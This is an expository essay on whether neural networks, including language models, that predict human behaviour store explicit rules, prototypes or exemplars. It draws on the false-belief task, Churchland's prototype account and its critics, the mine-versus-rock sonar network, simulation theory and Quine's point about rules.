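# Whether neural networks store explicit rules or prototypes for modelling human behaviour

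## What it means to predict human action with a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical connection strengths, which it learns from examples rather than getting from a programmer. Researchers use such networks to predict what people will do, such as which of two gambles someone will take, how they will play against an opponent, or where they will look for something they have put away. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what a network has to contain to do this well. It might contain general principles about people, or a stock of typical situations, treating each new situation like the one it most resembles.

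Suppose Anna puts an apple in the left-hand of two boxes and leaves. While she is away, Ben moves the apple to the right-hand box. Anna comes back hungry, and the task is to predict which box she will open first.

Anna will look in the left-hand box. A system could predict this from the principle that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, since Anna wants the apple and believes it is where she left it. A system could also predict it without representing Anna's belief at all. In many stories, someone hides a thing and leaves, a second person moves it, and the owner returns and looks in the old place. A system trained on enough of these stories can match Anna's story to the pattern and supply the usual ending. Both methods give the same correct answer, so we can't tell from that answer which one the system used.

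The dispute over rules and prototypes concerns the network that makes the predictions. It is easily confused with the separate question of how human minds are organised. Astronomers use equations to predict the motion of planets, even though the planets contain no equations. Similarly, a network could use a general formula to predict a person who acts purely from habit, or it could predict a clerk who follows the rulebook to the letter by comparing the clerk's current case with past ones.

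### Folk psychology and the false-belief task

People make predictions like the one about Anna all day. Philosophers call this ability folk psychology, and psychologists more often call it "theory of mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes it roughly as the capacities to predict behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, attribute mental states, and explain behaviour in terms of those states. "Folk psychology" also names the theory that many philosophers think underlies the ability, a set of laws about how beliefs and desires relate to one another and to action. The entry's 2025 revision treats that view as mainstream in analytic philosophy but gives several reasons to doubt it. People can have the ability without the theory, so from here on "folk psychology" means the ability.

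Someone might be able to predict what people will do without having a theory of why they do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He may reason that Betty wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that, other things being equal, people act on their beliefs to get what they want. Or he may just rely on the fact that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that John does the second, and that other philosophers have exaggerated how much people reason about beliefs in ordinary life.

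John uses a generalisation either way, but one applies to more situations than the other. "Most drivers stop at red lights" doesn't help John predict what Betty will do once she has parked and gone indoors, and it may give the wrong answer if she is driving a bleeding passenger. The principle about beliefs and desires covers both cases, provided John can work out what Betty believes and wants.

It is hard to test when children become able to predict people's actions from their beliefs. People's beliefs are usually true, so a child can say where someone will look just by saying where the thing is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner avoided this problem in 1983 with what psychologists now call the false-belief task. A puppet named Maxi hides some chocolate in a "cupboard" (a cardboard box) and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a second box, the "refrigerator".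 Maxi returns and announces that he is going to get his chocolate. The experimenters stop the action, check that the child has followed the story, and ask where Maxi will look. Children up to about four typically answer the refrigerator, where the chocolate really is, while children over five typically answer the cupboard.

Children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right on tasks like this, usually in the preschool years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. On the standard interpretation, the younger children do not yet understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. Other researchers think they do understand this but fail because of the demands of the task. Some claim that even infants understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict.

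Children who have mastered the false-belief task start to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) compare two explanations in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* One is that the children understand belief but are confused by the odd control question. The other is that they use a shortcut: someone who can see what is going on knows and will succeed, and anyone else will fail. A child using that shortcut passes the Maxi test without any concept of belief, because there are only two places to look and failing means going to the wrong one, the cupboard. So even in children, passing the test doesn't show how they reached the answer. They may have understood belief, applied a cruder rule or remembered a story.

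### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

The vocabulary for the rest of the argument comes from research on how people sort things into categories.

A rule is a generalisation that applies to every case meeting its conditions, however unlike past cases the new one is in other respects. The stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) also uses, is that a bachelor is an unmarried man. An unmarried hermit of ninety qualifies exactly as well as an unmarried student of twenty. (Psychologists of categorisation often reserve "rule" for something a person can put into words. Nothing here requires that.)

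A prototype is a representation of the typical member of a category, against which new cases are compared. The typical bird is small, has feathers and flies. A penguin does not fly, but it shares enough with the typical bird to count as an atypical bird.

An exemplar is a single remembered case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on concepts gives the example of someone who remembers a metal spoon and a wooden spoon. This person has no average spoon in mind and calls a new utensil a spoon if it is similar enough to either of the remembered ones.

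In Anna's case, the rule is the principle about belief and desire, the prototype is a sort of averaged scene of an owner coming back to the wrong place, and an exemplar might be the story of Maxi.

Prototype and exemplar models both classify things by resemblance, which can mislead. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children insist it is still a dog, but a comparison of appearances would classify it as a raccoon. Rules also tend to use only one or two features, while a comparison uses all of them, including irrelevant ones.

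Telling a prototype from a store of exemplars is harder, since anything close to the average is usually close to some remembered case as well, so experimenters look at the errors. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review a study in which macaques learned two families of shapes, each with a few exceptions that looked as if they belonged to the other family. An animal that remembered individual cases would have classified the exceptions correctly. One macaque had 15,000 tries at just four of them and kept putting them in the wrong family, as one would expect of an animal that compares everything with an average. Two of the three macaques eventually learned the exceptions.

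Experiments on people give mixed results too. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, taught volunteers to tell apart two invented species of cartoon animal. Accuracy fell as the animals got further from the typical member of their species, as it would if the volunteers were comparing them with a prototype. But during learning they correctly classified 83% of the animals they had studied and 77% of new ones equally far from the prototype, a gap that a prototype alone does not explain. By the final test the gap was no longer reliable. One system can evidently use both prototypes and memories of individual examples, and the mix can shift with practice, so there is no reason to assume that a network must use only one.

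### How a network gets from a situation to a prediction

A network consists of units, each of which takes on a numerical value called its activation. Input units receive a description of the situation, output units give the answer, and connections run between them. Each connection has a weight, positive or negative. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sets it out, the influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is

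influence = (activation of *i*) × (weight from *i* to *u*)

and *u* adds up all the influences that reach it. In the simplest kind of network, *u* switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold and stays off otherwise.

A very small network can model Anna's story. If we assume Ben always moves the apple, the network needs two inputs, whether the apple is now on the right and whether Anna watched the move, and one output, whether she opens the right-hand box.

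| Apple now on the right | Anna watched | She opens the right-hand box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the false-belief story. It turns out that no network with only inputs and an output can produce this table. Call the two weights *v* and *w* and the threshold *t*. The last row requires 0 > *t*, so *t* is negative. The two middle rows require that neither *v* nor *w* exceed *t*, so *v* + *w* is at most 2*t*, and since *t* is negative that is less than *t*. But the first row requires *v* + *w* to be greater than *t*. (This is the mirror image of a famous limitation that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969.)

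A hidden layer, meaning units between the inputs and the output, solves this problem, and two units are enough. One switches on only when the apple is on the right and Anna watched, the other only when the apple is on the left and she did not. The output switches on if either of them does. This network gets every row right by storing two cases, and it has no unit for what Anna believes. A larger network might have such a unit, whose activation depends on where Anna last saw the apple and feeds every prediction about her, including what she will say if Ben asks her where it is. Both networks would give the same outputs on the four rows of the table.

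Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs an example through the network, and compares the output with the correct answer. For a connection that runs straight into an output unit, the classic correction is

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation of *u* − actual activation of *u*) × activation of *i*

where the learning rate is a small number that keeps each step small. Hidden units have no "desired activation" to compare with. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into it accordingly. After enough examples the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input.

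The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Similar inputs often land near each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that sorts animals by their features. An imperfect description of a donkey will probably still be classified as "donkey" if it lies closer to the donkey point than to any other. The philosopher Paul Churchland based his case for prototypes on this picture. The picture is not enough on its own to show that a network uses prototypes, though, because the activations of a network that computes a strict rule are also points in a space.

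A language model is a much larger network that takes text as input. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network's layers turn them into a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in real text, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. This basic training doesn't teach the model about beliefs separately. If a model predicts Anna's action correctly, whatever makes that possible got into the weights because it helped predict text.

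To get a prediction of someone's action from a language model, one gives it a story that stops before the last word. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available models this way on 192 short passages. In each passage, a character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and someone moves it to another, such as a basket, while the first character is either present or absent. The passage then stops at a phrase like "John looks for the book in the", and the measure is the log probability of "box" minus that of "basket". In 14 of the 41 models, this difference shifted reliably in the right direction with what the character could know. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. These models are small by current standards and accuracy rose with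 size, so the scores are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

Both the models and the human readers were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". A pure rule about belief and action would not produce this difference. Patterns of wording in ordinary text could, and the size of the human effect was well within the range that the models produced.

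### Which networks are at issue

General language models, the kind behind chatbots, have the widest range and are the hardest to interpret. Their training text includes stories, gossip, advice columns and psychology textbooks, very likely including the Maxi story, so a correct answer could always be due to resemblance to something in that text. Researchers respond by writing new stories or by using tasks that don't involve stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 play repeated rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the usual names, against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adapted to its opponent's level and outperformed the human players, which is hard to explain as recall of a story. But the evidence consists of choices and equations fitted to them, and Sohail and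 colleagues caution that identical choices need not come from the same process.

Other researchers take a general language model and fine-tune it, or continue its training, on records of what people chose in psychology experiments. Centaur is the best-known result. Such a model starts with what it learned from text, so it is difficult to say how much of its success comes from the experiments.

Some researchers train small networks from scratch on a single decision task, such as choosing between two gambles. The inputs are payoffs and probabilities, and the output is the chance that a person picks the first option. Such a network is not trained on text, so its predictions cannot come from anything people have written about each other. Researchers can also examine every unit in a network this small, but their findings may not apply outside the task.

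### Why the answer matters

Rules and resemblance give the same predictions in ordinary cases, but their predictions differ when the circumstances or the person are unusual. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, still missed that the person would know it held popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) retells the case and points out that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. A model with a good rule about belief but a poor grasp of what people can see through plastic would make the same mistake.

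Either kind of network can get people wrong. Suppose Ben has played this trick for years and Anna now expects it. A network that works out what she believes will correctly predict that she looks in the right-hand box, while one that relies on the typical story will predict the left. Now suppose that Anna watched Ben move the apple but has kept her apples on the left for ten years, and reaches there without thinking. The principle about belief and desire now wrongly predicts that she reaches to the right. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2025 that the belief–desire model deals badly with whole classes of action, including habits, fast skilled movements and many emotional reactions. So anyone relying on a network that predicts by resemblance should worry about people far from the typical case, even if their reasons are simple. If the network uses a rule about belief and desire, they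 should worry about people who act from habit or in a temper, however typical those people are.

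## Churchland's case for prototypes and the replies to it

Paul Churchland, the best-known defender of the prototype account, started out describing folk psychology as a set of laws. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that explaining an action always presupposes some law, at least a rough one, connecting the person's state of mind with what the person does. "Ben ran because he was afraid of the dog" explains why Ben ran only if frightened people tend to run. Churchland thought that one could recover a large body of such laws from ordinary explanations. His law about action, in plain English, goes roughly like this:

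> Someone who wants *p*, and who thinks that doing *q* will lead to *p*, will do *q* if they can, unless they have a competing desire or would rather get *p* some other way.

In Anna's case *p* is having the apple and *q* is opening the left-hand box. But *p* and *q* are variables that can stand for any propositions, so the same psychological law also covers a finance minister trying to bring down inflation. Churchland compared it with the law of physics that a body accelerates at *f*/*m*, the force on it divided by its mass, which holds whatever the values of *f* and *m*.

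He did not think the laws were true. They shed almost no light, he wrote, on sleep, mental illness or the way infants learn, and people were hardly better at explaining behaviour with them than Sophocles had been. He expected neuroscience to replace them, a view known as eliminative materialism. That prediction has little bearing on how a network stores what it has learned, since a system can store a false theory as rules just as easily as a true one. ("Folk psychology" here means the theory, which is only one of the senses that Stich and Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?*, distinguish.)

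### Understanding as recognition

By 1988 Churchland had changed his mind about what it is to know a theory. In *Folk Psychology and the Explanation of Human Behavior* he still defended the view that folk psychology is a theory. His opponents included philosophers who see folk psychology's purpose as normative and simulation theorists, who think we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. But he now thought that little or no human understanding, including a physicist's understanding of physics, consists of stored sentences.

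Churchland developed prototypes as an alternative to explicit rules in his book *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989). A trained network responds to typical cases of a category with a characteristic pattern of activation in its hidden layer, which is the prototype, and to less typical cases with nearby patterns. On his account, we understand a thing when it activates the right prototype in us.

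Fujiwara (2022), in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* ("Churchland's Neurocomputational View of Theories"), retells two of Churchland's examples. In one, someone sees a bit of string sticking out of a bush, the sight activates the "mouse" prototype, and they realise that the string is a tail. In the other, Jupiter's stripes make sense once the planet activates the prototype of a spinning, deformable body. In both cases the prototype contains far more information than the input. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a largely admiring review of the book, reports Churchland's estimate that a typical prototype carries information on at least a hundred million elements. A glimpse of a tail can therefore activate most of what one knows about mice at once, without any chain of inference.

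Spelled out for the case of people, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training gives a network weights that divide the space of its hidden activations into regions, one for each category, and each region has a typical point.
2. The network recognises a new case when that case produces a pattern of activation at or near one of these typical points.
3. Understanding something is the same kind of process as recognising it.
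4. We understand people in the same way as we understand everything else.
5. The human brain is a network of this kind.
6. Therefore we understand people, and predict what they will do, by activating prototypes and not by deducing their actions from stored laws.

Churchland's conclusion is about human brains. A version of the argument about an artificial network that predicts human behaviour can drop the premise about the brain, but the premises about typical points must be true of that network. Churchland's main illustration of those premises was a much smaller network that classified sonar echoes.

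### The network that tells mines from rocks

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder, which Churchland called a mine, or from a rock of roughly the same shape. The task is hard because the echo changes with the angle at which the sound strikes the object, so two echoes from the same object can look quite different.

Gorman and Sejnowski turned each echo into 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. These numbers set the activations of 60 input units, which fed a hidden layer of up to 24 units, depending on the version. The hidden layer fed two output units, one for "mine" and one for "rock". Backpropagation set the weights.

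Gorman and Sejnowski had 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from the rock. They divided the echoes into 13 sets, trained the network on 12 and tested it on the other, and repeated this until every set had been used as the test. With no hidden layer, the network classified 77.1% of the test echoes correctly. With 12 hidden units it reached 84.7%, and doubling the hidden layer to 24 did not help. Scores varied a good deal between test sets, apparently because some contained angles that were rare in training. When the training echoes were chosen to cover all the angles, accuracy with 12 hidden units rose to 90.4%. One would expect a system that works by resemblance to depend on its training examples in this way, although a network that had learned a rule badly might do so too.

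The network has 12 hidden units, so each echo becomes a point in a 12-dimensional space. Before training, the mine and rock points are jumbled together. Each weight adjustment moves the points, until most of the mines lie on one side of a boundary and most of the rocks on the other. Churchland describes each region as having a centre, where the most typical echoes land, with odd or degraded echoes further out.

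It is less clear that the network compares new echoes with those centres. An output unit only checks a weighted sum against a threshold, but this can amount to the same thing. Let *h* be the point for a new echo, *m* the typical mine and *r* the typical rock. The echo is closer to the mine than to the rock when

|*h* − *m*|² < |*h* − *r*|²

and multiplying out the squares turns this into

2(*m* − *r*) · *h* > |*m*|² − |*r*|²

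The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The left side is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, and the right side is a threshold. So an output unit with the right weights gives exactly the same answers as a comparison with two prototypes.

The same kind of description fits any threshold on a weighted sum, which weakens Churchland's case. If we reflect any point on the mine side of the boundary across it to get a point on the rock side, we can describe the unit as comparing echoes with those two points, even if neither is typical of anything. To show that the network classifies by prototypes, one would have to show that the typical points in particular affect its answers.

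McCauley thought that Churchland neglected experimental psychology, the discipline best placed to supply this kind of evidence. The idea of a prototype comes from that field, as does much of the evidence that these networks resemble people. Psychologists would look at which cases the network gets wrong, as they did with the macaques that kept misclassifying the exceptions.

Exemplars could also explain much of the network's success. Gorman and Sejnowski tried a method that keeps every training echo and gives a new echo the label of the stored echo it most resembles. On the same data, it scored 82.7%, two points below the network. A network with more hidden units than it needs may do something similar. McCauley reports Churchland's observation that such a network can handle its training cases with a series of ad hoc solutions without finding a response that works for new ones. So even on Churchland's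 account, training does not guarantee that a network learns prototypes.

### From echoes to people

Extending the sonar example to Anna's behaviour requires several further assumptions. The sonar network chooses between two labels supplied by its builders, but nobody could list everything a person might do. Each of its 60 inputs also always has the same meaning, whereas Anna's behaviour depends on relations, such as who moved the apple and who was watching. If Anna glances back through the window as the apple is moved, the prediction flips, even though the rest of the scene is unchanged. Training could shape a network's hidden space so that this glance greatly shifts the point representing the scene. But something in the network would then register whether Anna saw the move and give that fact the same weight as a rule about belief would.

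McCauley raised a related problem about context. Churchland argued that the physicist Christiaan Huygens came to see light as a wave because he already had prototypes for sound, and in the right context light activated something close to them. McCauley objected that this doesn't explain how Huygens came up with the context, or how a network could tell which part of its input is to be understood and which is background.

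The same gap appears with people. Anna's return might activate "owner goes back to the old place" or "victim who has learned to expect the trick", depending on what the observer knows about her history with Ben. Picking out the relevant facts from that history is a large part of the task. A language model given the whole story has the context, but Churchland's account does not explain how the model selects from it.

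There is also a difference between recognising something and predicting what it will do. In the sonar task the label is the answer. With people, a network has to get from the type of situation to an action, and Fujiwara argues that Churchland's account has trouble with steps like this. In his example, two visitors to an aquarium see an animal swimming upside down, and both recognise it as a horseshoe crab. Only one of them can get from "horseshoe crab" to "swims on its back", so only that visitor can explain the sight. Yet Churchland may have to say that the two have the same theory of aquatic animals, because he compares theories by the distances between their prototypes:

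similarity = 1 − average of ( |*L*₁ − *L*₂| / (*L*₁ + *L*₂) )

Here *L*₁ is the distance between two prototypes in one network, *L*₂ is the distance between the corresponding two prototypes in the other, and the average runs over all the pairs. If every distance matches, the similarity is 1. Two networks could match perfectly by this measure on how close misers are to gamblers and to thieves, yet predict different things about what a miser will do with a lottery win.

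Churchland measured similarity this way to answer an objection from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. They had argued that nobody can say whether two networks share a concept without first saying what each dimension of their hidden spaces stands for. Churchland replied that the dimensions do not matter. Two networks can sort faces in the same way even though their hidden units respond to different features, just as two maps can show the same town even if one is upside down.

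Fujiwara thinks the model may work for perception, where identifying the object can be the entire task, but that Churchland was mistaken to extend it to almost everything people know. If Fujiwara is right, the weak point in Churchland's argument is the premise that understanding is the same kind of process as recognition.

### Whether prototypes combine

Fodor and Lepore's better-known objection is that prototypes, unlike concepts, do not combine. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. So the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" do not by themselves determine the prototype for "pet fish", although anyone who understands the two words can understand the phrase. Fodor and Lepore concluded that concepts cannot be prototypes.

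Defenders of prototypes have a decent answer in this case. People have seen goldfish in bowls, so they may have learned a separate prototype for pet fish. They can also use general knowledge, such as the fact that a pet has to fit in the house. This answer is weaker for less familiar phrases. Everyone knows what would count as a pet fish whose owner is afraid of water, even though hardly anyone has a prototype of one.

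Beliefs and desires make the problem much larger, because they combine without limit. In a village with 20 people, 50 movable objects and 100 places to put them, there are 20 × 50 × 100 = 100,000 possible beliefs of the form "Anna thinks the apple is in the box". Adding what someone else thinks about such a belief ("Ben thinks Anna thinks the apple is in the box") gives 19 times as many, or 1.9 million, and one more layer gives about 36 million. If each of these is then paired with something the person might want, no training set could include typical examples of most of the combinations. Churchland's 1981 law covers all of them with two variables, *p* and *q*, but a prototype, at least as he later described it, has no variables to fill in.

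He could reply that everyday prediction rarely needs anything so elaborate. His 1988 paper lists simple generalisations, such as that angry people tend to be impatient and that people denied food get hungry. He claimed there were thousands more, and that folk psychology perhaps relies mostly on simple concepts like these. They contain no embedded propositions, and a prototype of an angry person would serve just as well as a law about anger. This seems right for such cases, and it suggests that a network could predict much ordinary behaviour from prototypes but still fail when the outcome depends on exactly what somebody believes.

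In *Contrary Views*, a review of a later collection of essays by Paul and Patricia Churchland, Chater (2000) puts the point about combination in terms of language. Explanations by belief and desire draw on everything a natural language can express, because any statement can follow "she believes that". In Chater's view, network researchers had responded in one of two ways. Some had built networks that implement structured, sentence-like representations by new means, and so offered no alternative to them. The others had kept to problems that don't require such representations, such as reading single words.

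The Churchlands pointed to a mathematical result that networks can approximate practically any function. Chater compared this with the fact that sums of sine waves can approximate practically any curve. Neither result shows which problems the method can solve in practice.

Part of Chater's case is out of date. He wrote that the sciences of the mind had made no progress on anything that requires everyday knowledge of the world, and that networks were far too limited to change this. Language models now answer questions that require such knowledge, but Chater's question still applies to them. A model that relies only on resemblance to whole situations should eventually fail as combinations of beliefs and desires become less like those in its training text. If a model copes with such unfamiliar combinations, it may instead be using structured representations that it formed during training.

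Chater also complained that there was "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for patterns of activation. Without such a theory, it is hard to say what makes a researcher right to call some region of the hidden space the prototype of a deceived owner.

Andy Clark thought the Churchlands exaggerated the contrast between regions and sentences. *Dealing in Futures* takes up Churchland's suggestion that a network could have one region for a mouse eating sesame seeds and another for a mouse eating hickory nuts. Such a network has something corresponding to the sentence "the mouse is eating sesame seeds", even though the region looks nothing like a sentence. Clark added that people use sentences to describe protein folding without supposing that proteins contain sentences.

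Clark is right that a network can represent a fact without storing it as a sentence, but his example does not solve the problem of combination. The regions for sesame seeds and hickory nuts might have nothing in common that would help the network with a mouse eating cheese. For that, the network needs a representation of the mouse that stays the same whatever the mouse is eating. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Fujiwara discusses, made a similar point about people. We can picture a dog without ears, so our idea of a dog must have parts that we can change one at a time.

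### Structure without exceptionless rules

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson took a position between Fodor's and Churchland's. They agreed with Fodor that a system needs representations with reusable parts to handle new combinations. For example, "Anna" has to make the same contribution to "Anna saw Ben" and "Ben saw Anna", and the word order has to affect the meaning. But in their 1989 paper *Representations without Rules*, they denied that such a system also needs exceptionless rules for moving from one representation to the next.

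One of Horgan and Tienson's examples is a basketball player with a second to decide what to do with the ball. She has to keep track of who is where, who is guarding whom and who is good at what. Any player could be in any position, so she needs representations whose parts she can recombine. But Horgan and Tienson doubted that any precise rule gives her decision for every combination of these facts. "Pass to the unguarded player" holds only if other things are equal, and the list of other things is endless. A network suits this kind of problem because many considerations can affect its activations at once, to different degrees, and the output depends on their combined effect.

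The belief–desire law has the same character. It holds unless the person has a competing desire or prefers another method, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. So a network that predicts people might represent Anna, the apple and her belief about it as separate parts, and still reach a prediction by weighing many things together. Such a network would not be using a rule to predict what Anna will do, if a rule has to apply to every case that meets its conditions. It also would not be comparing her situation with a typical scene, since it could handle combinations unlike any it was trained on. Finding structured representations inside a network therefore does not show how the network gets from them to its predictions. Horgan and Tienson argued that a system like this is possible, but that does not settle whether ordinary training produces one.

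### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's different question

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published an argument that resembles Churchland's, since it also reasons from facts about networks to the conclusion that folk psychology is false. They trained a small network with four hidden units to correctly classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Nearly all of the weights contributed to every answer, so no particular part of the network stored "dogs have fur". When they trained a second network on the same statements plus one more, its weights differed throughout from those of the first.

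Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that separately cause what the person does. Egan (1995) gives an example of each in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, and he may have forgotten nothing else. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and it makes sense to say that only the first desire took her to the office. Ramsey, Stich and Garon found nothing in their network that could disappear or act separately in this way. They concluded that if human memory works as the network does, beliefs do not exist.

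Egan accepts that the network stores its information this way but rejects the conclusion. She argues that a representation can be spread over many units and still cause things. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. Egan says Martin Davies and others also saw networks like this as a threat to belief, and she replies that in everyday life we talk about beliefs without claiming anything about how the brain stores them.

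This dispute is about the person who has the beliefs. The network models Anna's memory, and the question is whether her belief about the apple is a separate item in her head. The answer doesn't settle whether a network that predicts Anna's behaviour applies the belief–desire law to her or matches her to the typical owner who comes back and looks in the wrong place.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network learned that dogs have fur, but no single unit or weight stored that fact. A network that predicts human behaviour could likewise store a general principle about people across many units and weights, so failing to find a single unit that stores the principle doesn't show that the network never learned it.

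## What would count as a stored rule or a stored prototype

If a network can spread a general principle over many units and weights, we need some way other than finding a single unit to tell whether it contains one. Asking a language model is not enough, because accepting a generalisation about people is a different ability from predicting what they will do. If we tell the model that someone sitting at a bar wants a beer and has no stronger desire that gets in the way, it will almost certainly answer, as nearly anybody would, that this person will typically order one. Stich and Ravenscroft, who use this example, argue that the generalisations people accept need not be what their heads contain.

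Part of their reason is that people accept too many of these generalisations to have stored them one by one. Anyone who accepts the one about beer will accept any number of others, such as that someone who thinks all scorpions are poisonous, and then learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to think that Henry's pet is poisonous. People presumably work such generalisations out from something more abstract. The generalisations that people recognise as obvious are also probably not enough to predict what anyone will do, so the mechanism must use information people can't report as well. Grammar seems to work like this. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is wrong, but if the linguist Noam Chomsky is even roughly right, most of them would need lessons in linguistics to understand the rules they rely on.

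David Lewis called the obvious generalisations of folk psychology "platitudes". One could collect them and organise them into a theory from which they all follow. Stich and Ravenscroft call such a theory an external account of folk psychology, because it need not describe anything in people's heads. An internal account describes the mechanism that produces the predictions. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that several quite different external theories, all about equally simple, might fit the same platitudes. Similarly, a researcher could turn a language model's answers into an elegant theory of human action and still not know how the model predicts what a person will do.

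People also anticipate each other without putting anything into words. When an umpire throws a star player out of a baseball game, spectators immediately look at the hot-tempered manager, expecting him to storm out of the dugout. A cat anticipates which way a mouse will run, presumably without words. Stich and Ravenscroft leave open whether describing, explaining and predicting people all draw on one body of information or on several. So a language model might use the principle about belief and desire when asked to explain what Anna did, but use some other method to predict what she will do.

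### Statements, instructions and things that are neither

Jerry Fodor explained how people tie their shoes by imagining a little man in the head who keeps a library. To tie a shoe, he takes down the volume on shoe-tying and follows its instructions one at a time. In a finished theory, stupider and stupider little men replace him, until the remaining steps are so simple that the nervous system can do them directly. Stich and Ravenscroft add that for some tasks he might need two books, one of statements about the subject and one of instructions for using them.

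For predicting Anna, the book of statements might contain "people look for things where they believe the things are". The other book would tell the little man to find out what Anna wants and what she believes, find the statements that apply, and draw the conclusion. But he might also get by with the instructions alone:

> Find the thing the person wants. Find the last place they saw it. Predict that they will go there.

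These instructions make no claim about people, so they can work well or badly but can't be true or false. This matters to Stich and Ravenscroft because eliminative materialists say that folk psychology is a false theory, which a set of instructions can't be. For the question of how a network stores what it has learned, whether the instructions can be true matters less than how widely they apply. They apply to Anna, to the finance minister who has mislaid his speech, and to anybody else who wants something and has seen it somewhere. A network that worked like this would contain something general, even though no part of it meant "people look for things where they believe the things are".

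A network may store information in a form other than sentences or instructions. In some networks this information translates directly into sentences, but in others there may be no unique and well-motivated translation. Two researchers could then examine the same weights and write different but defensible lists of what the network has learned about people. There would be no single right answer about which rules the network contains, although the researchers could still find out how it responds to new cases and which of its parts produce which predictions.

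### Predicting people by deciding for them

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris proposed that much of folk psychology requires no store of information about people in the first place. Their view is called simulation theory. On this view, we predict someone by using our own decision-making system:

1. Imagine being in the other person's situation, with their beliefs and desires wherever these differ from your own.
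2. Feed these pretend beliefs and desires into the system you normally use to decide what to do.
3. Let it reach a decision, but don't act on it.
4. Predict that the other person will do what you decided.

To predict what Anna will do, you would pretend to be hungry and to have last seen the apple in the left-hand box. You would then decide, within the pretence, to open that box, and predict that she will too. This works if you have imagined her state of mind correctly and she makes decisions in much the same way as you do.

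Some critics say that simulation couldn't work, or that it must itself rely on stored rules about people. Stich and Ravenscroft reject both criticisms and count simulation as a real alternative. But they don't believe people use it, because they think it poorly explains the results of experiments on how people acquire and use these skills.

A small network trained only to predict choices between gambles can't use its own decision process to simulate people, because it makes no choices of its own. A language model is a better candidate, since people now use language models for tasks in which the model has to choose what to do. If such a model predicted people by simulation, its own preferences would affect its predictions. Training it to take more risks, for example, should make it predict that other people will take more risks too, even if none of the training examples were about other people.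 We would not expect this change in a model that kept its information about people separate from its own decisions.

Simulation also leaves much of the dispute between rules and prototypes unresolved. Before you can pretend to believe what Anna believes, you have to work out what she believes, and you might do so with a rule (she believes the apple is where she last saw it) or by recognising a familiar kind of story. The decision-making system you then use could also rely on rules or on resemblance to your own past decisions.

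### Many rules for the same behaviour

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it accurately. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, as a schoolchild learning a foreign language can state a rule of its grammar. Chomsky and his followers wanted a category between these two, because native speakers seem to follow a grammar that they can't state. But two different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, so Quine asked what could make it true that speakers follow one set and not the other.

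Anna's boxes raise the same difficulty. Suppose everyone either wants the apple or wants to avoid it, and has to open one box. We could describe what they do with one rule:

> People open whichever box they believe will give them what they want.

Or we could use two:

> People open the box they believe the apple is in if they want it, and the other box if they want to avoid it.

Both descriptions give the same answer in every such story, so testing a network on more of these stories cannot show which description it follows.

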